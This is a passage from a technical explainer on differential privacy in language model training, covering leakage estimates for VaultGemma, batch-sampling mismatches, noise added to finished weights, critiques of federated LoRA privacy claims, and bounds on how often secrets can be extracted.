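Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate the leakage under a simplifying assumption instead. They suppose that the loss is linear, so that a record's gradient is the same at every step. The final parameters are then just the sum of all the gradients and all the noise. Along the direction of the record's gradient, the attacker has to tell

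Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T)

where Binomial(T, q) is the number of batches that the record entered and N(0, σ²T) is the accumulated noise. For VaultGemma the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 194, in units of C, and the record adds about 4. On this estimate, the sequence shifts the result by only about 2% of the noise's standard deviation, and the true leakage would be far below an epsilon of 2.

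The advantage comes entirely from the random batches. If every record took part in every step, the record would add T in total and the noise would have a standard deviation of σ√T, so an attacker with only the final model would have exactly the same odds as one who watched all T steps. With random batches, an attacker who watches every step can look for the few in which the record stands out, which is impossible with only the final model.

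Steinke and colleagues tested the estimate by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 model on PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations. Their planted records used tokens that never occur in the real data.

| Batch size | Standard epsilon | Estimate from linear loss | Measured by audit (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The standard epsilon more than triples as the batch gets smaller, but the other two columns and the model's quality hardly change. This suggests that much of the increase reflects what an attacker could learn from the intermediate models. However, an audit finds only what its attack can detect, and nobody yet knows how to design the best planted records for language models. Steinke and colleagues also built cases that leak more than their estimate. Some exceed it by at most about 3%, but others, whose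 training data is engineered to store the whole history of training in the final weights, leak as much as the standard accounting allows.

Other researchers have replaced the assumption of convexity with a limit on where the parameters can go. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, proved that the privacy loss levels off without convexity if the program moves the parameters back into a fixed region after each step. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a bounded region when the gradient does not change too abruptly. These results do not contradict Annamalai's, because a bound can level off at a value too high to be useful. Kong and Ribero's bound for this case compares the width of the region with the noise in a single step, which for a model with a billion parameters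 would probably give an epsilon far above the standard one. If the parameters are not confined to a region, their bound keeps growing with the number of passes over the data.

Newer work has not closed the gap. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (October 2026) avoids adding up the privacy loss of each step by randomising the training objective once at the start, but its proof needs strong convexity and a restricted type of model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits in many settings have come within about 30% of the theoretical epsilon, including some in which the attacker sees only the final model. This looks inconsistent with the audits of Gemma 2, but Annamalai's review of earlier audits offers a likely explanation. The close matches for final models came from training without random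 batches, where hiding the intermediate models should not be expected to help.

Modi and colleagues also modified DP-SGD to drop suspicious-looking records during training. The scores used to choose these records depend on other records only through the noisy model, so the proven epsilon stays the same. Existing audits then measure an epsilon close to zero. Modi and colleagues accept that this could mean either that the modified training leaks less or that the audits are too weak to detect the leak.

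Google DeepMind can prove an epsilon of 2 for VaultGemma. The published weights probably leak less than that epsilon allows, but nobody has proved a smaller one.

### Why the same epsilon can mean different things

A privacy accountant computes epsilon for an idealised algorithm, but the program that trains the model may differ slightly, most often in how it forms batches. Most training software shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and works through them in order, because hardware runs fastest on fixed-size batches and picking records at random from a huge dataset is slow. For years, developers trained on shuffled batches but reported the epsilon for independent random sampling. The 2016 paper described this shortcut.

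Chua and colleagues give an example in which epsilon is below 1.96 with random sampling but above 10.99 with shuffled batches, which is almost no better than with batches in a fixed, known order. With the noise multiplier raised to 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 with random sampling and above 0.26 with shuffled batches.

The proof uses a simple attack. Suppose every record except one adds −1 to its batch's sum, and the remaining record either adds +1 or is blank and adds nothing. Shuffling produces batches of equal size, so before noise every batch has the same sum except the one containing the remaining record. That batch's sum is higher than the others by 2 if the record adds +1 and by 1 if it is blank. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, these gaps are four and two standard deviations, so the attacker looks for the batch with the highest sum and checks how far it is above the rest. Independent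 sampling prevents this because batch sizes vary and a record may not appear at all.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, found the problem in audits of trained models. For a small image classifier with a stated epsilon of 1.0, they measured an epsilon of at least 3.46 with batches of 100 records. With batches of 1,000 they measured 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value. Some programs also take a common shortcut, cutting the data into batches first and then shuffling only the order of the batches. With a stated epsilon of 0.1, the researchers measured at least 1.00 for this shortcut. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and an attacker who could interfere with training, but a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold in those cases too.

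Google DeepMind avoided the mismatch by using truncated Poisson sampling, a method from *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The program samples each record independently, as the accounting assumes, then adds blank records or discards some to reach a fixed batch size. VaultGemma's batch could hold 524,288 sequences (four at a time on each of 2,048 chips, 64 times per step). The number of sampled sequences averages 517,989 with a standard deviation of about 720, so it would have to be nearly nine standard deviations above average to overflow the batch. The accounting covers that possibility by adding a tiny amount to delta.

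Random sampling need not make the model worse. When Chua and colleagues trained models on about 46 million advertising records to predict clicks, truncated Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar accuracy at the same noise level. At a low epsilon, shuffling needs more noise to actually meet the stated privacy guarantee, and with that noise it performed worse than truncated Poisson sampling. At a very high epsilon, shuffling performed better.

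Another difference is in the division by batch size, which can leak information even though it happens after the noise is added. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the divisor can depend on the data. If a program divides by the actual batch size, or by an expected size computed from the number of records, adding one record changes the divisor slightly, which rescales the noise on every parameter by the same tiny factor. An attacker cannot detect this from one parameter, but can estimate the noise scale more precisely by looking at more parameters.

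Wang and colleagues calculate that in some settings an attacker who correctly detects a record in half of the cases where it was present would have a false alarm rate below 20%, though the usual accounting implies a rate above 40%. They also audited four published DP-SGD programs on small image datasets and measured more leakage in all four than the usual accounting allows. Three of the programs rely on Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP training, which has changed its divisor from the actual batch size to the expected batch size, and then to the expected size rounded down. Two models trained with the same settings in different versions of Opacus can therefore have the same stated epsilon but different real guarantees.

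The problem disappears if the divisor is a fixed number that does not depend on whether the record is there, because dividing by it is then post-processing. VaultGemma's accounting compares two datasets of equal size, one of which has a blank that contributes no gradient in place of a sequence. The expected batch size is the same for both, so dividing by it reveals nothing about the sequence.

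## Can the noise be added to the finished weights instead?

Output perturbation, which adds noise once to the weights of a normally trained model, avoids the per-record gradients and per-step noise of DP-SGD. It works with existing training software, and because it releases only one noised result, privacy loss does not add up over thousands of steps. Ponomareva and colleagues count it among the earliest approaches to training models under DP.

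It is hard to know how much noise to add, because that depends on the sensitivity of the trained weights, meaning how much one record can change them. For some simple models, there is a proof that this change is small, but there is no such proof for language models.

### Models for which it works

Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, study training that finds the weights w with the lowest average loss over n records. Their bound on sensitivity assumes that the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that the gradient for a single record is never longer than L, and μ-strongly convex, meaning that the loss curves upward everywhere with curvature at least μ. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and at distance r from that point its gradient is at least μr long.

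Suppose that dataset D has its lowest point at w, and that D′, which replaces one record of D with another, has its lowest point at w′. At w′ the average gradient over D′ is zero. The average gradient over D differs from it in only one of n terms, and that term is at most L long in each dataset, so at w′ the average gradient over D is at most 2L/n long. By strong convexity, the same gradient is at least μ times the distance between w and w′. Therefore

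‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2L / (μn)

Changing one record changes the slope of the loss function only slightly, and the more sharply the loss curves, the less its minimum moves. Lowy and Razaviyayn show that for some losses the minimum moves by half of this bound, so the general bound can't be improved by more than a factor of two.

Writing Δ for the sensitivity, they then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

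σ = Δ · (c + √(c² + ε)) / (√2 · ε), where c = √ln(2 / (√(16δ + 1) − 1))

Unlike the textbook formula, this one holds for any epsilon.

Suppose a developer trains a spam filter on a million messages by logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of a message one weight and adds up the results. There are 10,000 features, scaled so that each message's feature vector has length at most 1, so L is 1. Logistic regression is convex but not strongly convex, so the developer adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, with μ = 0.01. The penalty is the same for both datasets and therefore cancels when they are compared. The sensitivity is 2 / (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 0.0002. For an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, σ is about 5.9 times the sensitivity, or 0.0012.

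Across 10,000 weights, this noise has a length of about 0.12. It raises the filter's average loss by less than 0.002, whereas a filter that always answers fifty-fifty has a loss of 0.69. With a thousand messages instead of a million, the noise would be about 118 long, while the trained weights can be at most 100 long. Requiring a delta of zero also makes the noise longer, because the noise then has a different shape and its average length is proportional to the number of weights instead of the square root of that number. For the million messages, its average length would be 2 instead of 0.12.

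A larger penalty reduces the noise but makes the model fit the data less closely. Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2020), in *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, conclude that private models may need a stronger penalty than ordinary ones, because the drop in noise can outweigh the worse fit. They also point out that the derivation assumes training reaches the exact lowest point. If training may stop up to a distance r from that point, the sensitivity can rise by 2r. In the spam example, stopping 0.0001 away would double the noise. Methods that randomise the training objective had a similar problem. According to *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, earlier versions had to add noise to the weights as well, to cover inexact optimisation.

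### Stopping before the lowest point

Another approach gives up on the lowest point and bounds how far ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can drift. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a "bolt-on" method from 2016 that does this for convex losses. Imagine two training runs that start from the same weights and use the same batches, except that one record differs. With a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate η, only a step that uses the differing record can widen the gap between the two sets of weights, and with batches of b records it does so by at most 2ηL/b. Over k passes through the data, the gap is at most

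2kηL / b

With ten passes, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 1,000, the spam filter would have a sensitivity of 0.002. This is ten times the earlier figure, but training would need no penalty and would not have to reach the lowest point. The bound does not depend on the number of records, so a larger dataset reduces the noise only if the developer also uses bigger batches, smaller steps or fewer passes.

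Watson and colleagues prove a more general result. They call an algorithm β-stable if replacing one training record changes the model's loss on any example by at most β. If the loss is also strongly convex with constant λ, the replacement moves the weights by at most √(2β/λ). This covers many variants of SGD that had no privacy analysis, but the square root makes the bound, and therefore the noise, large. For the million-message spam filter, it gives a sensitivity of 0.2, a thousand times the direct bound.

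### Why language models are different

Both arguments fail for a neural network because its loss is not convex. The loss may have many low points, so changing one record can send training to a different one. Gradient steps can also push two runs apart. If the gradient changes by at most B times the distance moved, one step can multiply the gap between two runs by 1 + ηB. Even if ηB were only 0.01, ten thousand steps could multiply an early difference by about 10⁴³. Real training runs surely don't drift apart like this, but the proof can't rule it out, so the noise has to be large enough to cover it.

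Measuring the drift doesn't solve the problem either. A developer could train a model with and without a certain document and measure how far apart the weights end up, but that gives the distance for only one document and one dataset. The sensitivity is the maximum over all possible documents and datasets. Much of the research on stability has the same limitation. Watson and colleagues note that many published results hold only on average over an algorithm's random choices, while their theorem needs a worst-case bound.

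*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) describes a way to avoid the problem by replacing the network's loss with a convex polynomial that approximates it. This limits what the model can learn. The convex theory also applies if a developer trains only the last layer of a language model, because the prediction error is convex in that layer's weights, but the layers below it then stay unchanged.

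### Capping the whole change

A developer can force the sensitivity to be finite for any model by limiting how far training moves the weights. They take the difference between the weights before and after training and, if it is longer than some fixed length C, shrink it to C. Whatever the training data, the resulting weights are within C of the starting weights, so any two possible results are at most 2C apart. The sensitivity is therefore at most 2C, and adding noise in proportion to 2C gives a valid guarantee.

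The problem is that 2C does not depend on the number of records. DP-SGD caps each record's contribution separately, but here all the records share one cap, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a single record that accounts for the entire change in the weights.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a favourable test because it trains far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning. It freezes the model and trains a small adapter made of pairs of thin matrices. The product of each pair is added to one of the model's large weight matrices. An adapter trained for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) has 24,772,608 parameters, under 1% of the full model.

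For an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, the textbook formula sets the noise on each parameter at 4.84 × 2C, or about 9.7C. The total length of the noise is about 9.7C times the square root of the number of parameters (about 4,977), so the noise is about 48,000 times as long as the change it is supposed to hide. Balle and Wang's exact condition reduces this to about 37,000 times, which makes no practical difference. To make the noise only as long as the capped change, the developer would have to accept an epsilon of about 50 million.

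A different shape of noise would not help. In *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose noise that they calculate is about eleven times shorter than Gaussian noise in high dimensions. Their proof treats the noise's length and direction separately and appears to omit the factor for how thinly noise of a given length is spread over a high-dimensional sphere. With that factor included, the proposed noise is no shorter than Gaussian noise.

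### Averaging models trained on separate data

A developer can reduce the sensitivity by splitting the records into m separate shards, training one model on each, capping the length of each model's change at C, and averaging the changes. Each record affects only one model, so it moves the average by at most 2C/m. With a thousand shards, the length of the noise on the adapter would be about 48 times C. Reducing it to C would take about 48,000 shards, and with a million records, each model would then train on about 21.

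An adapter trained on 21 records will learn little that generalizes. The average will also be shorter than C, because the models' changes will point in different directions and partly cancel. Averaging makes sense only for models that started from the same weights. LoRA complicates it further, because multiplying the averages of two matrices does not give the average of their products.

If the developer splits the data until each shard holds one record, and trains each model for a single step, the procedure becomes one step of DP-SGD on the full dataset. DP-SGD improves on this by repeating such steps, each from the updated weights, and by choosing batches at random.

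PATE, described in *DP-UTIL* (2021), also trains many models on separate data, but it adds noise to their votes on each answer, not to their weights. One record can change only one model's vote, so the amount of noise doesn't depend on how many parameters the models have. The developer must keep the models private.

### What noise on finished weights does in practice

Bossy and colleagues tested how much noise a fine-tuned language model can tolerate, without trying to meet any privacy guarantee. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on medical questions and answers, mixed with real clinical notes from a research collection of 1,304 records about 296 patients. They included 30% of the notes ten times each. After training, they added Gaussian noise to the adapter's weights.

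The discoverable extraction test measured memorisation of the notes. A note counted as memorised if the model's 50-token continuation closely matched the original, as judged by BLEU, a score for overlapping words and phrases. A result of 1 would mean the model had reproduced every note tested. Accuracy is the average score on medical exam questions.

| Noise per weight (standard deviation) | Memorisation, notes included once | Memorisation, notes included ten times | Accuracy |
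|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.301 | 0.553 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.305 | 0.552 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.288 | 0.551 |
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.099 | 0.541 |
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.511 |
| 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.384 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.110 |

Noise of up to 0.01 had almost no effect. At 0.02, memorisation of the repeated notes fell by two thirds and accuracy fell by about one point. At 0.03, memorisation had nearly gone, but the model had also lost about a third of its accuracy gain from fine-tuning (the original Llama scored about 0.43). At 0.04 the model did worse than the original Llama, and at 0.05 it was useless.

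Memorisation probably falls before accuracy because reproducing a passage takes 50 correct tokens in a row, while an exam question takes one correct choice. If noise lowers the chance of each correct token from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting 50 in a row falls from about 61% to 8%.

Bossy and colleagues found that noise gave no better combination of accuracy and memorisation than stopping the fine-tuning earlier, despite the attractive result at 0.02. In another run, they clipped gradients much more tightly than usual and added no noise. Memorisation of the repeated notes fell from 0.424 to 0.093, and accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.536. Adding noise to the finished weights seems to undo some overfitting that the developer could have avoided.

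The test probably also understates how much training data the noised models retain, because it used greedy decoding and included neither repeated sampling nor further training.

None of this noise carries a formal guarantee, as Bossy and colleagues say, because nothing limited how far one note could move the adapter. For noise of 0.03 to give an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, they would have had to cap the length of the whole adapter's change at about 0.003, which is less than a millionth per weight. With a cap of 1, the epsilon would have been about 2,500.

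### Telling calibrated noise from noise labelled "DP"

The same Gaussian noise on a set of weights can give a strong guarantee, a weak one or none, because the level of privacy depends on the training algorithm that produced the weights, as *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) notes. A paper that claims an epsilon for noised weights should contain:

1. a statement of what counts as one record;
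2. a clipping step or a theorem that limits how far one record can move the weights;
3. a noise level computed from that limit, epsilon and delta, by a formula that is valid at that epsilon;
4. a total that covers every noised result anyone receives.

Two recent papers on federated learning show how these can be omitted. In federated learning, several organisations or devices, called clients, each train on their own data and send only their weight changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends back the result for another round. In both papers the clients fine-tune LoRA adapters and add noise to them before sending them, so each round uses output perturbation.

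*FedMentor* (Sarwar and Roy Dipta, 2025) fine-tunes small language models on three collections of social media posts about mental health. Each collection is treated as one client, with epsilons of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of s/ε, where s is a fixed number between 0.004 and 0.012 that depends on the layer and on which of the two LoRA matrices the weight is in.

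The method does not limit the length of the adapter's change, so the sensitivity is unknown and the stated epsilons have no basis. The calculation also leaves out delta. The values of s reflect how badly noise in each part of the network affects the model's output, which is a different kind of sensitivity from the one used in DP. By the textbook formula, at a delta of 10⁻⁵, these noise levels would be enough for the stated epsilons only if one record could move the adapter by no more than about 0.001 to 0.0025 in total, which the method does not ensure.

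The server also cuts the noise by 20% whenever the model's quality falls below a threshold, which weakens any protection the noise gives. Sarwar and Roy Dipta report quality within 0.5% of training without noise, but acknowledge that they did not account for privacy loss across rounds or test the models with attacks. For the collections with epsilons of 1.5 and 2.0, the noise is below 0.01 per weight. Bossy and colleagues saw almost no effect on memorisation in that range, though on a different model.

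In *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), each client scales down its two LoRA matrices so that each has a norm of at most C, then adds noise using the standard formula. The sensitivity is therefore finite, and the noise is proportional to it. But *DP-FedLoRA* sets the sensitivity to C. It defines neighbouring datasets as differing in one sample, and changing that sample could in principle turn a matrix of norm C into its negative, which is a distance of 2C away.

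They also use the formula at an epsilon of 25, far above 1, where it no longer holds. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, the formula gives noise of 0.19C. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, this noise would give an epsilon of about 35 if the sensitivity were C, and gives about 96 when it is 2C.

That figure is for one matrix sent once. Xu and colleagues run 200 rounds with two of 20 clients in each, so an average client sends its matrices 20 times, and the server they want to guard against sees all of them. Together, k independent Gaussian releases are equivalent to a single release with √k times the ratio of sensitivity to noise. With one pair of matrices per round, k is 40 and the total epsilon is about 2,400.

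On an adapter the size of the one Bossy and colleagues trained, even this noise would be nearly a thousand times as long as the capped change. When Xu and colleagues combined the clients' adapters in the simplest way, the noise lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 44.6 to 42.5, and the score on CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning, from 38.1 to 22.7. They compare these scores with fine-tuning without noise, not with the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the noised adapters learned anything useful.

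## How much extraction does a privacy guarantee still allow?

A valid epsilon and delta limit how often any attack can recover a secret from a model, but the limit depends on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the model. A chance of one in ten billion can grow several times over and still be negligible, but the same growth from one in three would make recovery nearly certain.

### From epsilon to a chance of extraction

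Take a training record that contains the words "her account number is" followed by a number. The attacker knows the words and wants the number. Let k₀ be the prior baseline, the best chance anyone could have of guessing the number without seeing a model trained on that record. If the number occurs in only one record, (ε, δ)-differential privacy implies

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε · k₀ + δ

Post-processing already gives a limit of this form for one fixed value of the secret, such as 4417, but with k₀ replaced by the attack's chance of outputting 4417 when the model was trained without the record. Averaging both sides over all possible values, weighted by each value's probability of being the true one, turns the left side into the attack's chance of success. On the right side, the model never saw the record, so the attack's output doesn't depend on the secret and matches it with probability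 at most k₀.

Google DeepMind's guarantee for VaultGemma has an epsilon of 2, so e^ε is about 7.39, and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose one training sequence contains a random ten-digit number. A guess made without the model has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being right. With the model, the chance is at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ plus the delta, or about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than one in a billion. For a random four-digit code, the chance rises from 10⁻⁴ to at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,350.

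The same inequality applies to ordinary prose. Suppose a particular 50-token passage occurs in one training sequence, and an attacker samples once from the model, prompted with the text before the passage. If the sample reproduces the passage with probability 0.001, the threshold that Cooper and colleagues use for extractable text, then a model trained without the sequence would reproduce it with probability at least about 0.00014. That second model would have to assign an average probability of about 84% to each token of a passage it has never seen. Few passages are that predictable unless they are boilerplate or the rest of the corpus contains something very similar.

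An extraction attack can also serve as a membership test. The tester runs the attack and concludes that the record was in the training data whenever the output is the true secret. If the record was absent, the test gives a false alarm with probability at most k₀. If it was present, the test detects it exactly as often as the extraction succeeds. Any limit on membership tests with a false-alarm rate of k₀ is therefore also a limit on extraction. For an epsilon of 2, the earlier limit was about 7.4% detections at 1% false alarms, so a secret that a blind guess would get right 1% of the time is extracted at most about 7.4% of the time.

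### Tighter versions of the bound

The bound comes from research on reconstruction, in which an attacker tries to rebuild a whole training record from a model. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) assumed an attacker who knows every training record except one, and proved the e^ε · k₀ limit for guarantees with a delta of zero. Their limit also covers approximate reconstructions, because the attacker succeeds by getting within a chosen distance of the record. Here k₀ is the chance that the best guess made without seeing the model gets that close.

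They tested this attacker on image classifiers, using a second neural network to reconstruct the missing image from the classifier's weights. The attack worked on classifiers trained without DP but failed on those trained with DP, even when epsilon was far too large to prevent membership inference. The noise hardly reduced the classifiers' accuracy on handwritten digits.

When delta is above zero, the simple bound cannot fall below delta, however long the secret is. A random 20-digit number is ten billion times harder to guess than a ten-digit one, but VaultGemma's bound falls only from 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A single (ε, δ) pair describes Gaussian noise poorly here, because the same noise also satisfies smaller deltas at larger epsilons, and those pairs can give tighter bounds for long secrets.

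It is better to use the whole curve that gives, for each false-alarm rate, the highest detection rate that any membership test can reach. For a single release with Gaussian noise, extraction succeeds with probability at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(k₀) + μ)

where μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the normal probability function from Balle and Wang's condition, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With μ = 0.5, the release has an epsilon of 2 at a delta of about 10⁻⁵. For a ten-digit number the simple bound is about 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from delta, whereas the curve gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. For a four-digit code the two are close, at 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.4 × 10⁻⁴.

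DP-SGD draws random batches, so its curve has no such formula. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, compute the curve by simulation. They draw many samples of the noisy values an observer would see if the record were absent. For each sample, they calculate how many times more likely it would be if the record were present, and they keep the fraction k₀ with the highest ratios. The bound is the total probability of the kept samples if the record were present. This works well when k₀ is 0.1 or 0.001, but at 10⁻¹⁰ they would need at least ten billion samples to keep even one.

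The researchers also built an attack to see how much extraction is possible within the bound. The attacker has a shortlist of records, computes the gradients each would have produced, and picks the record whose gradients best match the noisy ones. The researchers tested the attack with ten equally likely candidates and 100 training steps, in settings that all had an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. When each batch included about 1% of the records, the bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When nearly all the records were in every batch, the bound was 35%, and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time.

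In both settings the simple bound, e^ε · k₀, is about 5.5, which doesn't limit a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore far too pessimistic when the attacker has a short list of candidates. Two models with the same epsilon can also differ by a factor of almost two in how often a record can be reconstructed.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the same curve limits several kinds of attack. They apply it to the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which have an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. Under the standard conversion from epsilon, an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points, but the curve limits the rise to at most 52.

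They also report a gain of less than 0.001 points for inferring whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. An attacker who always answers "no" is already right 99.99% of the time, so the average gain would be tiny even if the attack identified everyone who has the disease. By contrast, for a secret with 10,000 equally likely values, the formula above lets the chance of extraction rise from 0.01% to about 1%, if the census release behaves like one Gaussian release with the same 52-point maximum.

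### Any number of prompts, and a list of guesses

An attacker can adapt each prompt to the model's previous answer and may end up with several guesses at the secret. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) extends the bound to this attacker, who may send unlimited prompts, read the model's probabilities for every next token and use any decoding method. The attacker then submits at most m guesses and succeeds if one of them is the secret.

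Their bound depends on how many guesses the attacker lists but not on how many prompts they use, because prompting a finished model is post-processing. For a list of m guesses, k₀ is the total probability of the m likeliest values. With a million guesses at a random ten-digit number, k₀ rises to 10⁻⁴, and at an epsilon of 2 the chance of success is at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The attacker's prompts must not depend on the true secret. A researcher who samples a model 1,000 times and counts a success if any output matches the known text has in effect made 1,000 guesses.

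They also show that the bound cannot be improved without using more information than the DP guarantee. Suppose a record contains a secret that is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers, and a procedure publishes one number. If the record is present, the procedure publishes the true secret with probability 6.45%, and otherwise publishes a number drawn at random from all 100. If the record is absent, it always draws at random. The procedure therefore publishes the true secret 7.39% of the time when the record is present and 1% of the time when it is absent, a ratio of e². When the record is present, it publishes each of the other numbers about 0.94% of the time instead of 1%. The procedure satisfies DP with an epsilon of 2, and an attacker who guesses the published number succeeds as often as the bound allows.

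Nobody would train a language model this way, but Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on DP-SGD can also come close to the limit when the attacker sees every noisy gradient. That limit is computed from the noise itself and can be far below e^ε · k₀.

### How unpredictable a secret has to be

The bound can be turned around to find which secrets a given epsilon protects. The usual measure of unpredictability for this purpose is min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value. A random four-digit code has a min-entropy of about 13.3 bits, and a random ten-digit number has 33.2. To keep the chance of extraction below τ, for any τ up to one half, it is enough that

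min-entropy ≥ 1.44 · ε + log₂(m/τ)

This is the condition e^ε · m · 2^(−min-entropy) ≤ τ after taking logarithms, and 1.44 is log₂ e. With an epsilon of 2, one guess and a risk limit of 1%, the secret needs 2.9 + 6.6 = 9.5 bits of min-entropy. Three random digits have just under 10 bits, which is enough, but two digits are too few. With a thousand guesses instead of one, the requirement rises to 19.5 bits. With one guess and an epsilon of 10, it rises to 21.1 bits.

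Che and colleagues prove that this rule is exact when all values are equally likely, meaning that below the threshold, some procedure with the same epsilon exceeds the risk limit. When some values are likelier than others, the rule is always sufficient but sometimes stricter than necessary. The rule assumes a delta of zero, but a delta as small as VaultGemma's makes no practical difference to a 1% limit.

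Each unit of epsilon lets an attacker gain at most 1.44 bits of information about a record. Deciding whether a record was in the training data takes only one bit, and if it was equally likely to be in or out, an attacker can be right with probability up to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Recovering a random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits. A large epsilon can therefore protect a long random secret while guaranteeing almost nothing against membership inference. The table shows the highest chance of success with one guess and a delta of zero.

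| What the attacker wants | Blind guess | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 10 | Epsilon 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the record was used | 50% | 88% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| A random four-digit code | 0.01% | 0.074% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| A random ten-digit number | 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9% |
| A random 20-digit number | 10⁻²⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² |

At an epsilon of 10, the guarantee is worthless for the code and strong for the ten-digit number.

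Some developers need to protect only the contents of a secret. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, describe a trading company that trains a code assistant on its own software. Employees may already know that a secret trading algorithm exists, so hiding whether its files were in the training data would add unnecessary noise. They propose dropping that requirement and instead capping the attacker's chance of reconstructing each secret, based on the chance of guessing it beforehand, with stricter caps for more sensitive secrets. The company then has to list its secrets and every record that contains them, which they suggest may be the hardest part in practice.

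### Secrets that are easy to guess

Most secrets in real text are not random digits. If 5% of people chose 1234 as their four-digit code, the min-entropy would be 4.3 bits instead of 13.3, and at an epsilon of 2 the bound would rise from 0.074% to 37%.

What the attacker already knows also counts. A ten-digit telephone number has ten unknown digits only for someone who knows nothing about it. If the area code and the next three digits are on the owner's website, four digits are left and k₀ is 10⁻⁴. Che and colleagues define k₀ as the chance of guessing the secret given everything the attacker knows, including all the other training records. The home address on fifty web pages may therefore have a k₀ close to 1 before the model learns anything from the fiftieth, and the bound then allows extraction almost every time. (When all the copies are in the data that the guarantee is meant to protect,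 a separate calculation for groups of records applies.)

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, measure how much this matters. They use a guarantee against replacing a record, and derive a version of the bound that stays below 1 even for easily guessed secrets:

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/k₀)

Under this formula, the model can multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most e^ε. In the coin-flip survey, e^ε is 3, which gives the rise from 10% to 25%. When ε is 2, a secret with a k₀ of 10% can be extracted at most 45% of the time.

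They compare secrets by the attacker's advantage, which is the gain in the chance of success as a share of the largest gain possible. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, an epsilon of 17.8 is enough to keep the advantage at or below 5% for a random nine-digit number. Epsilon has to be 2.37 for the most likely name in a gap in the Enron emails, a public collection of a collapsed energy company's correspondence, and 0.25 for the most popular nine-digit password.

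The figures for names and passwords depend on how the researchers estimated the attacker's guesses. For passwords, they assumed a standard statistical pattern in which a few choices are extremely popular. For names, they used the original GPT-2's probabilities. Different estimates would be unlikely to change which figure is larger, given the gap between 17.8 and 0.25.

VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 looks sufficient for the names, but that figure is for replacing a sequence with a blank. The comparable epsilon for replacing one sequence with another could be as high as 4.

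Swanberg and colleagues also bound the number of people whose secrets an attack can extract, provided that the secrets are independent of each other. If delta is zero, a large number of extractions is no more likely than if each secret leaked independently with its own maximum probability. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a random four-digit code in the training data, and the replacement guarantee has an epsilon of 2. Blind guessing gets about one code right on average. An attacker with access to the model gets at most about 7.4 right on average, and the chance of getting 20 or more is at most about one in 10,000.

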